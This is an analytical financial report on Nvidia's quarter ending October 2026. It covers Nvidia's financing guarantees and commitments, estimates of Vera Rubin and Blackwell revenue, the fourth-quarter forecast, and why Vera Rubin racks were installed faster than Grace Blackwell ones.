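| Part of the total | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supply commitments | $390 billion | Reported |
| Guarantees, at their maximum | $118 billion | Reported |
| Remainder | $32 billion | Calculated |
| Total | $540 billion | Reported |

The remainder is close to the $29 billion of cloud agreements that Hudson Labs found in the previous quarter's accounts, so it probably consists mainly of those. Shilov's total has no published breakdown to confirm this. Under the agreements, Nvidia pays cloud companies, some of which are also its customers, for computing capacity.

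The $540 billion includes payments Nvidia expects to make to suppliers in return for parts, as well as guarantees it would pay only if something went wrong, so it isn't a forecast of Nvidia's losses or spending. Tunguz's August total of $581 billion was higher because he also included leases and the $101 billion of shares, so the lower figure in November doesn't mean that Nvidia had reduced its commitments.

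### Nvidia's reply

Kress answered the objection in August by saying "We're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia had recruited six large financial firms, including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to help raise over $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. If these firms put their own capital at risk, they have a reason to reject weak projects.

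The difference between a guarantee and a loan matters less than Kress implied. A guarantor takes on much of the risk that a lender would otherwise bear, without paying any money at the start. Outside investors also have less reason to examine a tenant closely when Nvidia has promised to cover part of their losses.

In November, Kress said Nvidia would remain selective about future financing and that its guarantees for AI clouds take effect only under certain conditions, as International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) also reports. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia plans to focus its support on land, power and buildings, charges all customers the same prices, and gives scarce hardware first to those with sites and funding in place. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25.

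Charging everyone the same price rules out hidden discounts for favored companies. The allocation rule is less reassuring, because a customer's funding can depend on a guarantee from Nvidia. The absence of payments is also weak evidence so far, because Nvidia signed the largest guarantee only in August, for unfinished buildings.

Kress's strongest evidence is that customers are using the machines. She said that Nvidia's hardware was running at full capacity at every hyperscaler and AI cloud it served, and that the rental price of B300 GPUs had risen more than 60% since their launch. If Nvidia's support had led customers to buy more GPUs than anyone needed, some GPUs would be idle and rents would be falling. But the demand may not last, because some of the companies paying these rents depend on money from investors, including Nvidia.

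### Whether support paid for any of the $20 billion

Published figures don't show how much, if any, of Vera Rubin's nearly $20 billion resulted from Nvidia's investments or guarantees. The Ohio guarantee is very unlikely to have contributed, because that guarantee covers future buildings and doesn't appear to cover computers. The smaller guarantees could have helped AI clouds secure space for their first racks, but Nvidia hasn't linked them to particular deliveries.

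Some of the revenue came from companies in which Nvidia had invested, almost certainly including CoreWeave. CoreWeave's money from Nvidia is mixed with its loans and its income from customers, so it isn't possible to tell which dollars paid for the racks. The $2 billion that Nvidia invested in CoreWeave in January would have bought at most about 290 racks at the reported price, and CoreWeave had seven months to spend it on other things before the first production racks shipped.

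Nvidia most likely supported these sales by giving customers time to pay. If customers took 60 days, about 70% of the quarter's Vera Rubin revenue would still have been unpaid on October 25, assuming even shipments from August 1 (60 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.70). If shipments instead climbed steadily from zero, the share would be about 91%. These illustrations are based on the previous quarter's average payment time for all customers, and some buyers may have paid in advance. Such credit is normal between large companies, and a new product always has many recent bills.

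## Blackwell's sales in the same quarter

Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin, probably earned Nvidia $70 billion to $80 billion from data centers in the third quarter, or 3.5 to 4 times as much as Vera Rubin. This is an estimate because Nvidia listed no Blackwell revenue among the data-center highlights that TechPowerUp reproduces, and Kress gave none in 东方财富网's abridged translation of the call. Nvidia had disclosed more in August 2025, when it reported that Blackwell revenue had grown 17% in one quarter, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

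### Estimating the figure

Nvidia's Data Center revenue was $107.6 billion. Subtracting Vera Rubin's nearly $20 billion leaves $87.6 billion, or $88.1 billion if "nearly" meant $19.5 billion. That is the upper limit for Blackwell's data center sales, which were almost certainly lower because the remainder also includes older GPUs, separately sold CPUs, and networking equipment.

Older GPUs make little difference. Hopper brought in about $2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary by VectorShift. StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the August call, puts Hopper shipments at less than 1% of Data Center revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2027, or under $0.9 billion. That percentage appears beside comments on China and may cover only shipments there, so it is safer to allow for as much as $2 billion in Hopper revenue.

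Networking is much larger. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it supplied $8.19 billion of Nvidia's $51.21 billion of Data Center revenue, or 16%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. In the previous quarter, its share was about 18%. If those shares held a year later, networking brought in $17 billion to $19 billion. Its share may have risen, because networking revenue was growing 162% a year while computing revenue was growing 56%.

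However, subtracting all networking revenue would understate Blackwell's sales. Nvidia partly credited NVLink for the growth of its networking revenue, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*, so it evidently counts the links between GPUs in a rack as networking. The $20 billion for Vera Rubin probably includes such links. If they accounted for $1 billion of it, subtracting both Vera Rubin and all networking would remove that $1 billion twice. The comparison with Vera Rubin would also be unfair, because only Blackwell's revenue would exclude NVLink.

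The next table shows three calculations. All amounts except Data Center revenue are estimates or assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center revenue (reported) | $107.6 billion | $107.6 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Vera Rubin | −$20.0 billion | −$20.0 billion | −$19.5 billion |
| Networking not counted as part of either platform | −$21.5 billion | −$9.0 billion | $0 |
| Older GPUs and separate CPUs | −$2.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | $0 |
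| Blackwell | $64.1 billion | $77.6 billion | $88.1 billion |

The low calculation assumes that networking had grown to 20% of Data Center revenue and excludes all of it. The middle calculation assumes networking revenue of about $18 billion, half of it from links inside racks. Nvidia's results don't support a share of exactly half, so $70 billion to $80 billion is a better summary than $77.6 billion. The high calculation is only an upper limit, since Nvidia certainly sold some network switches.

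Nvidia also uses the Blackwell name for gaming and workstation chips, which are different from the ones in its data-center racks. Their sales count as Edge Computing, which has included gaming since early 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. Edge Computing revenue rose from $7.2 billion in the second quarter to $8.2 billion in the third. Not all of that revenue came from Blackwell, but even including all $8.2 billion would raise Blackwell's total by only about a tenth.

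### Comparison with the previous quarter

Data Center revenue was $89.0 billion in the second quarter, and almost none of it came from Vera Rubin. HotHardware reports that shipments began in early August, after the quarter had closed. Nvidia's second-quarter release mentioned racks running at partners, but it was published a month after the quarter ended. The earlier test racks and CPUs would have added little.

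Data-center sales of everything except Vera Rubin therefore fell by between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 1% to 1.6%. They would have been flat only if Nvidia had earned that much from Vera Rubin in the second quarter. At the $7 million to $8 million per rack that one buyer reported, that would mean Nvidia sold about 110 to 200 racks before the date it says it began shipping them for revenue.

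The fall is too small to prove that Blackwell sales declined. If Hopper brought in close to $0.9 billion in the second quarter and nothing in the third, that drop would account for most or all of the fall at the lower end of the range. A 5% to 8% drop in networking revenue would also be enough. Blackwell sales were roughly flat, though they may have risen or fallen by a few billion dollars.

Flat sales were still a sharp change from the second quarter, when Data Center revenue grew by $13.8 billion from the $75.2 billion that Fortune (2026) gives for the first. Jon Peddie Research attributes that growth to Blackwell Ultra. Another increase of that size would have taken sales other than Vera Rubin to nearly $103 billion. The actual figure was about $15 billion lower, but it was 71% higher than Nvidia's entire Data Center revenue a year earlier.

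Nvidia had expected a worse result. Its August forecasts implied about $79.5 billion of data-center sales from products other than Vera Rubin, down 11% from the second quarter, or about 9% at the top of its forecast range for total revenue. Nvidia may simply have been cautious, but it seems to have planned for lower Blackwell sales while Vera Rubin production increased.

### Why other sales stopped growing

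Customers could have switched to Vera Rubin, suppliers could have moved their capacity to it, or data centers could have run out of space or power for more Blackwell racks. The evidence fits limited supply best, but the causes overlap, since a customer short of power has a good reason to choose the newer machine.

#### Customers switching

Some customers must have bought Vera Rubin instead of Blackwell, because the new racks produce more output from the same electricity. Hyperscalers had also put their first Vera Rubin racks into service quickly, which made switching less risky.

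Switching wouldn't necessarily reduce Blackwell sales, though. If Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, another customer can buy the racks the first one no longer wants. Blackwell sales would fall only if too few other buyers wanted the racks, and Nvidia would then probably have unsold stock or have to cut prices.

The best evidence that demand for Blackwell remained strong is the increase in rents for the B300, the Blackwell Ultra GPU, which Kress reported was more than 60%. Ignoring running costs, a cloud company that would have recovered the cost of a new GPU in 24 months at the original rent would recover it in 15 months if it charged 60% more. The faster payback gives cloud companies more reason to buy Blackwell systems, even with a newer platform on sale.

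The increase covers the whole period since the B300's launch, so rents could have leveled off between August and October without contradicting Kress. 东方财富网's summary describes them as still rising, which makes a leveling off less likely. Kress gave no dollar price and didn't specify whether the increase applied to short rentals or multiyear contracts. Few customers could rent Vera Rubin before November, so its effect on Blackwell rents may not appear until cloud companies have many more of the new racks.

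Kress linked the higher rents to cheaper AI. Token prices, meaning what users pay for a model's output, had fallen nearly 60% since May, and she said this had increased usage and the demand for computing. It may seem odd that GPU rents can rise while the product the GPUs make gets cheaper. But better software lets each GPU produce more tokens. If token prices fall by 60% and a GPU's output quadruples, its income rises by 60%:

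0.4 × 4 = 1.6

CoreWeave had achieved an improvement of that size on GB200 racks through software changes alone. The match with the B300's 60% is a coincidence, since the inputs come from different machines and periods. The calculation still shows how both trends can occur together.

Kress's other statements about demand are weaker evidence. She said the hardware was in full use, but Nvidia had already described its installed GPUs as "fully utilized" a year earlier, according to AllMind. Full use therefore can't explain why sales grew in one quarter and not in the next. Her statement also concerns machines that customers already own, not new orders.

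Kress described Grace Blackwell sales to hyperscalers as still strong, but they may not have been growing. In November 2025, after Blackwell Ultra had become Nvidia's leading product, she said that the original Blackwell "saw continued strong demand", according to Constellation Research. She seems to use such language for a product that still sells well while a newer one overtakes it.

#### Suppliers changing over

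Blackwell and Vera Rubin depend on many of the same suppliers, including TSMC, the makers of high-bandwidth memory and the factories that assemble racks. When a supplier moves a production line to Vera Rubin, it makes less for Blackwell unless it also expands.

In August, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) presented the forecast for fiscal 2028 as constrained by supply, and StatementDog lists memory, power, land and production capacity among the limits. Kress credited November's higher forecast partly to additional supply, which also suggests that supply had been limiting growth.

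The timing fits as well. Lee (2026), in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*, reported in late June that Nvidia's server suppliers expected to complete their product transition in the second calendar quarter and see an upswing from the third. Parts take roughly five months to become finished racks, so moving production to Vera Rubin between April and June would have reduced Blackwell supply from about September. The suppliers had an interest in reassuring their own investors, but Nvidia's results confirmed the upswing they predicted.

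Prices also suggest that physical output grew more slowly than revenue. The buyer who reported paying $7 million to $8 million for a Vera Rubin rack put the price of a GB300 rack at about $5 million. At that price, the Vera Rubin racks in the $20 billion would have brought in only $12.5 billion to $14.3 billion, and Data Center revenue would have grown 12% to 15% from the previous quarter instead of 21%. On this rough calculation, Nvidia's suppliers increased total output by 12% to 15%, and the whole increase went to Vera Rubin.

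It isn't clear how much of this was deliberate. Nvidia hasn't announced that it cut Blackwell production, and it sold about $8 billion more of its other data-center products than it had forecast. It may have planned a larger changeover and then found extra parts for Blackwell. Suppliers may also have kept some production lines on Blackwell longer than expected because orders were strong.

#### Space and power

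Nvidia told investors on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (August 2025) that "data centers are power limited". If customers could power only a fixed amount of new hardware each quarter, every Vera Rubin rack would take the place of Blackwell racks.

That isn't what happened in the third quarter. StatementDog reports that Nvidia earns $40 billion from each gigawatt of data centers equipped with Vera Rubin, up from $18 billion with Hopper. Vera Rubin's $20 billion would therefore need about 0.5 gigawatts:

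$20 billion ÷ $40 billion per gigawatt = 0.5 gigawatts

Other sales fell by at most $1.4 billion, which would have reduced the power needed by less than 0.1 gigawatts, even at Hopper's low revenue per gigawatt. The hardware Nvidia sold in the third quarter therefore needed at least 0.4 gigawatts more than the hardware it sold in the second. Counting racks and their power ratings gives a larger increase, because that method produced the earlier estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts for Vera Rubin.

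Customers could have bought some of this hardware before they had power for it, though Nvidia's preference for ready sites should have limited the amount. A lack of power may have kept total sales from growing even faster, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the growth went to one platform.

Power limits probably had more influence on what customers ordered. At a site limited to 100 megawatts, a Blackwell rack uses power that could produce more tokens in a Vera Rubin rack. In an older building, Blackwell can be the better choice. If the cooling and wiring can't support a 220-kilowatt rack, the owner has to buy a smaller system or pay for a renovation. Some Blackwell orders should therefore continue after Vera Rubin becomes plentiful.

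### The forecast for the fourth quarter

Nvidia expects fourth-quarter revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3% ($126.1 billion to $133.9 billion). The forecast assumes no revenue from data-center computing products in China. Analysts had expected $125.1 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

The extra week accounts for most of the increase. Nvidia's revenue averaged $8.9 billion a week in the third quarter, so fourteen weeks at the same rate would bring in $124.7 billion. The remaining $5.3 billion of the increase would come from higher weekly revenue, which would rise 1% at the bottom of the forecast range and 7% at the top. The analysts' $125.1 billion would have meant almost no weekly growth, though some of them may have overlooked the extra week.

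Nvidia may exceed its fourth-quarter forecast. Its third-quarter revenue was 7% above the midpoint of its August forecast. If it beat the midpoint of the new forecast by the same percentage, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $139 billion, and weekly revenue would rise 12%.

Nvidia appears not to have forecast Vera Rubin's share for the fourth quarter or when it will outsell Blackwell. It came closest in August, when management expected Hyperscale growth to speed up again in the fourth quarter as more Vera Rubin systems became available, according to HotHardware. That growth had already sped up in the third quarter.

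Nvidia hasn't published the pace of shipments in October, which would help answer the question. The table shows what different shipment patterns would mean for the fourth quarter. It assumes that shipments began on August 1, that total revenue is $130 billion and that data centers supply 92.9% of it, as in the third quarter.

| Calculated scenario | Vera Rubin revenue in the fourth quarter | Share of Data Center revenue | Other Data Center revenue |
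|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments ran at an even rate from August and stay there | $22.8 billion | 19% | $98.0 billion |
| Shipments climbed steadily until October 25, then level off | $45.6 billion | 38% | $75.2 billion |
| Shipments keep climbing at the same pace | $71.5 billion | 59% | $49.3 billion |

The first scenario is unlikely because a new product rarely starts selling at its full rate. In the last scenario, weekly sales of everything else would fall by almost half, which is hard to reconcile with Kress's description of Grace Blackwell and the rise in B300 rents. The second scenario is the most plausible, although weekly sales of everything else would still fall by about 20%, or by less if Nvidia beat its forecast again.

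Vera Rubin could outsell Blackwell with less than half of Data Center revenue, because some of that revenue comes from networking and older products. If Blackwell keeps its estimated share of non-Rubin revenue, Vera Rubin would overtake it at about 44% to 48% of Data Center revenue, or $54 billion to $58 billion in the fourth quarter. Vera Rubin's revenue in the second scenario is below that range.

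Vera Rubin is therefore more likely to pass Blackwell between February and July 2027, the first half of Nvidia's fiscal 2028. The company's growth forecast implies average Data Center revenue of roughly $170 billion a quarter that year, assuming data centers keep their present share of sales. Suppliers are already committing their new capacity to Vera Rubin, so Blackwell is unlikely to provide much of that growth. Vera Rubin could pass Blackwell later than this if the new racks have a serious fault or HBM4 is in short supply.

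## Two launches compared

In February 2025, Kress called Blackwell's ramp the fastest in Nvidia's history. In August 2026 she predicted that Vera Rubin's would be faster, and in November she reported that it was. In its first quarter of volume shipments, Vera Rubin earned nearly twice as much as Blackwell had in its own. But it made up a smaller share of Nvidia's sales than Blackwell had, and it probably had about four more weeks to earn revenue.

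### Blackwell's first quarter

Blackwell's launch quarter was the fourth of fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025. NVIDIA (2025) reported total revenue of $39.3 billion, including $35.6 billion from Data Center. Kress said on the earnings call that Blackwell had brought in $11 billion, more than Nvidia had expected. Jon Peddie Research describes the $11 billion as part of Data Center revenue, so it covers the same part of Nvidia's business as Rubin's $20 billion.

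Huang's written statement said only that Blackwell had achieved "billions of dollars in sales in its first quarter", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Smashes Earnings On Red Hot AI Demand For Double Year-On-Year Gains*. Kress gave the precise amount, as she later did for Vera Rubin.

| | Blackwell, quarter ended January 26, 2025 | Vera Rubin, quarter ended October 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the new platform (reported) | $11 billion | Nearly $20 billion |
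| Data Center revenue (reported) | $35.6 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Share of Data Center revenue (calculated) | 31% | At most 18.6% |
| Share of total revenue (calculated) | 28% | At most 17.3% |
| Start of sales | Early December 2024 | Early August 2026 |
| Days on sale in the quarter (calculated) | 48 to 57 | 77 to 86 |
| Revenue per week on sale (calculated) | $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion |
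| Change in other Data Center sales from the previous quarter (calculated) | About −$6 billion (−20%) | −$0.9 billion to −$1.4 billion (−1% to −1.6%) |

The December date comes from TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs*. In the calculations, "early" means the first ten days of the month.

Nvidia sold Blackwell in both eight-GPU servers and NVL72 racks from the start, while Vera Rubin's revenue came mostly or wholly from racks. A Blackwell customer could therefore start with a machine that fit in an ordinary data center.

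### Testing the claim

Revenue in dollars supports Nvidia's claim most clearly. Vera Rubin's nearly $20 billion is about 1.8 times Blackwell's $11 billion, a gap much too large to come from rounding. Dollar revenue reflects how much of the new platform Nvidia could build, deliver and charge for in one quarter.

Vera Rubin's $20 billion in revenue, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell's launch, doesn't show that Nvidia delivered more GPUs. In March 2024, Huang said a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, $11 billion would have bought about 275,000 to 367,000 GPUs, compared with an estimated 150,000 to 260,000 for Vera Rubin. The Blackwell count is probably somewhat high, because part of the $11 billion paid for CPUs and other components, so the true numbers could overlap. Nvidia still delivered more computing power with Vera Rubin. A Rubin GPU performs four-bit calculations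 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell GPU, so the Vera Rubin launch would have delivered 1.4 to 3.3 times as much computing power by that measure.

Blackwell's launch was clearly bigger as a share of Data Center revenue. Vera Rubin would have needed about $33 billion to match Blackwell's 31%. Share measures how far a new product has replaced the old ones, and it depends heavily on how well the old ones are selling. In Blackwell's launch quarter, Data Center revenue rose 16%, or about $4.9 billion, but Blackwell added $11 billion, so sales of everything else must have fallen by about $6 billion. Sales of the H200, the newest Hopper GPU, were still growing, so the decline came from other products.

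Nothing similar happened in 2026, when Nvidia's other data-center sales barely fell. But this explains only part of the difference. If those sales had also dropped 20% from the previous quarter, Vera Rubin's share would have been about 22%:

20 ÷ (20 + 0.8 × 89.0) ≈ 0.22

The rest comes from Nvidia's size. Its Data Center revenue had tripled in less than two years, so the $20 billion launch made up a smaller share of it than the $11 billion launch had.

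Measured from first shipment, Vera Rubin sold slightly faster than Blackwell. It brought Nvidia $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a week, compared with $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion for Blackwell. The ranges meet at $1.6 billion, so the two may have sold equally fast. The Blackwell dates are also less certain, because a release date isn't necessarily the date of the first sale. Dell announced in mid-November 2024 that it was shipping Blackwell NVL72 racks. If Nvidia's sales began then, Blackwell's weekly average falls to about $1.1 billion, well below Vera Rubin's.

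Vera Rubin's launch looks less impressive next to that of Blackwell Ultra, the improved GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Blackwell Ultra had become Nvidia's leading product by the quarter that ended in October 2025, at most its second on the market. Subtracting networking and Hopper from that quarter's Data Center revenue leaves roughly $41 billion for all Blackwell products. If Blackwell Ultra accounted for more than half of that, it brought in over $20 billion, at least as much as Vera Rubin did in its first quarter.

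Nvidia's record therefore depends on counting Blackwell Ultra as a version of Blackwell rather than a new product. This is reasonable because customers could install the new GPUs in nearly the same rack, but Nvidia hasn't published a definition of "product ramp" that settles the question.

One quarter is also a short period for judging a ramp. Blackwell's revenue more than doubled in its second quarter, to roughly $24 billion, based on Kress's statement in May 2025 that it had supplied nearly 70% of data center computing revenue. To grow as fast, Vera Rubin would have to bring in about $44 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the $45.6 billion it would earn if shipments climbed steadily until late October and then leveled off.

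### The month-long installation

Hyperscalers took about a month to put Vera Rubin into operation, compared with about two months for Grace Blackwell, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a report on Kress's call. Nvidia doesn't appear to have defined when that month begins or ends.

Accounts of the call describe the end of the launch differently. Kerravala writes that hyperscalers brought the platform "into production", while 钛媒体's *刚刚！从黄仁勋走后首份财报发布及说明会，我们看到了什么* (2026), a Chinese summary of the call, describes them as completing deployment. These milestones can fall on quite different dates. A cloud company may have its first racks serving users while it is still installing the rest of an order, and it can switch on a rack well before using it for customers' work.

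Kress told analysts that Nvidia considers whether a customer can connect the power and get the machines running in the quarter they arrive. It therefore seems reasonable to count the month from when the racks arrive.

Kress's one month can't include everything a new site needs. Nvidia says on-site deployment can take six months even where power, cooling and networking are ready. It expects to cut this to as little as 14 days with DSX POD, a design in which partners install and test the equipment in modular containers before shipping them. But the first containers won't ship until early 2027, so they can't explain Kress's figure. Most likely, it covers the time to get delivered racks working, perhaps only the first of them, in halls where the customer has already done most of the preparation.

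CoreWeave's public dates are consistent with this, although it is an AI cloud and not a hyperscaler. It had the NVL72 available to customers by October 1, at most 61 days after Nvidia's first production shipments. Its racks may have arrived later than the first ones, so CoreWeave could have taken well under two months to make them available after receiving them.

It is also unclear how many companies Kress had in mind. According to the 钛媒体 summary, racks are in service at all the major hyperscalers, which would include Amazon and Meta. Nvidia's release doesn't name either as running racks, so the average may cover only Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

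Kress estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data center could earn close to $50 billion a year, and that opening it a quarter early could bring in more than $10 billion extra. At that annual rate, opening a month early would bring in about $4 billion. The Vera Rubin racks sold in the third quarter would fill an estimated 0.5 to 0.9 gigawatts, so starting them all a month sooner could earn their owners roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. That is revenue before costs, and it assumes the racks have paying users immediately.

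Nvidia gains less from faster installation than the customer does, because it generally records a sale at delivery, whether installation then takes one month or two. Faster installation can still help Nvidia's later sales by freeing the customer's engineers for the next shipment. Installation speed is therefore better evidence of how well the racks work than of how quickly they sold.

### Blackwell's early faults

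Kress didn't give engineering reasons for the shorter installation time, but there are some in Blackwell's history, starting with a flaw in the GPU. In August 2024, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing circuits on a wafer, to raise the proportion of chips that worked. Huang said in October that the design flaw had been entirely Nvidia's fault and that TSMC had helped the company recover.

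This is strong evidence of a production problem because it comes from Nvidia. The problem helps explain why Blackwell reached customers so late in its launch quarter. But it can't explain why installation took two months, because Nvidia had corrected the chip before volume shipments began.

Faults in the racks are a better explanation. The Information reported in November 2024 that Blackwell GPUs were overheating in 72-GPU racks and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack's design several times. It reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders after racks overheated and the connections between chips malfunctioned. Such faults lengthen installation because engineers have to find the fault, replace the part and repeat the tests.

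Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia did not deny the first and called such engineering changes normal. The faults didn't stop Blackwell from reaching $11 billion in sales, though customers could also buy it in Nvidia's eight-GPU servers.

Gross margin provides some indirect evidence that Vera Rubin was easier to produce. In Blackwell's launch quarter, Nvidia's gross margin fell 1.6 percentage points, from 74.6% to 73.0%. In Vera Rubin's, it fell only 0.2 points, which Nvidia attributed to the early stage of Rubin production, according to 东方财富网. If the new platform caused the whole decline each time, Blackwell's margin was almost six points below that of Nvidia's other products, and Vera Rubin's was about one point below:

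Blackwell: 1.6 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 5.7 points

Vera Rubin: 0.2 ÷ 0.173 ≈ 1.2 points

Changes in prices and the mix of other products also affect margins, so neither result directly measures how well the factories performed. But the difference is what one would expect if the factories were wasting fewer parts and doing less rework.

### What Vera Rubin reused

Vera Rubin uses the same Oberon rack design as Grace Blackwell, with the same number of GPUs and CPUs. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* calls Vera Rubin a "third-generation rack-scale system", which makes sense if the GB200 and GB300 were the first two. When Vera Rubin launched, manufacturers had therefore been building racks to this design for well over a year, and customers had been connecting them.

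The reuse had limits. The main chips are new, and a Vera Rubin rack draws about 220 kilowatts, compared with roughly 120 for a GB200. Nvidia also removed the cables from inside the trays. When it presented the rack in January 2026, it said this made assembly and servicing up to 18 times as fast as with Blackwell. Much of the time is saved in the factory, but a tray without loose cables also has fewer connections that can fail in transport, and technicians can replace it faster if it fails.

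The familiar layout and the redesigned trays may both have saved time. The reported delay to the Kyber rack suggests that the layout mattered, because SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, a part that the Oberon rack doesn't have. Nvidia avoided that risk by introducing Vera Rubin's new chips in the Oberon rack, which already worked.

### Experience with liquid cooling

Most data centers cooled their servers with air before Blackwell. Operators of the GB200 NVL72 had to bring coolant to every rack, control its temperature and flow, keep it clean and watch for leaks. By the time Vera Rubin arrived, the largest cloud companies had been doing this for more than a year.

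Experience with Blackwell's liquid cooling plausibly shortened the installation of Vera Rubin, but the evidence is circumstantial. No hyperscaler appears to have published how much time this experience saved. Some companies also learned more from Blackwell than others. Google had been cooling its own AI chips with liquid since 2018, so it learned less than an operator that had used only air.

Some of the work was new for everyone. Vera Rubin cools the whole rack with liquid, while the GB200 used fans for some components. A hall built for 120-kilowatt racks may need larger pipes and power connections before it can take 220-kilowatt ones. CoreWeave used its June test rack to check its cooling control software, which suggests that even a company with many Blackwell racks couldn't just reuse its old settings. This early testing may have saved as much time in August as experience with Blackwell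 did.

How much each cause contributed depends on which Grace Blackwell racks Kress used for comparison. If the two months refer to the first GB200 installations in early 2025, much of the improvement may simply come from avoiding that product's faults. If they refer to GB300 racks from 2026, the new trays and the early tests would have to account for most of the month saved, because customers had already solved most of those problems and learned to manage the cooling.
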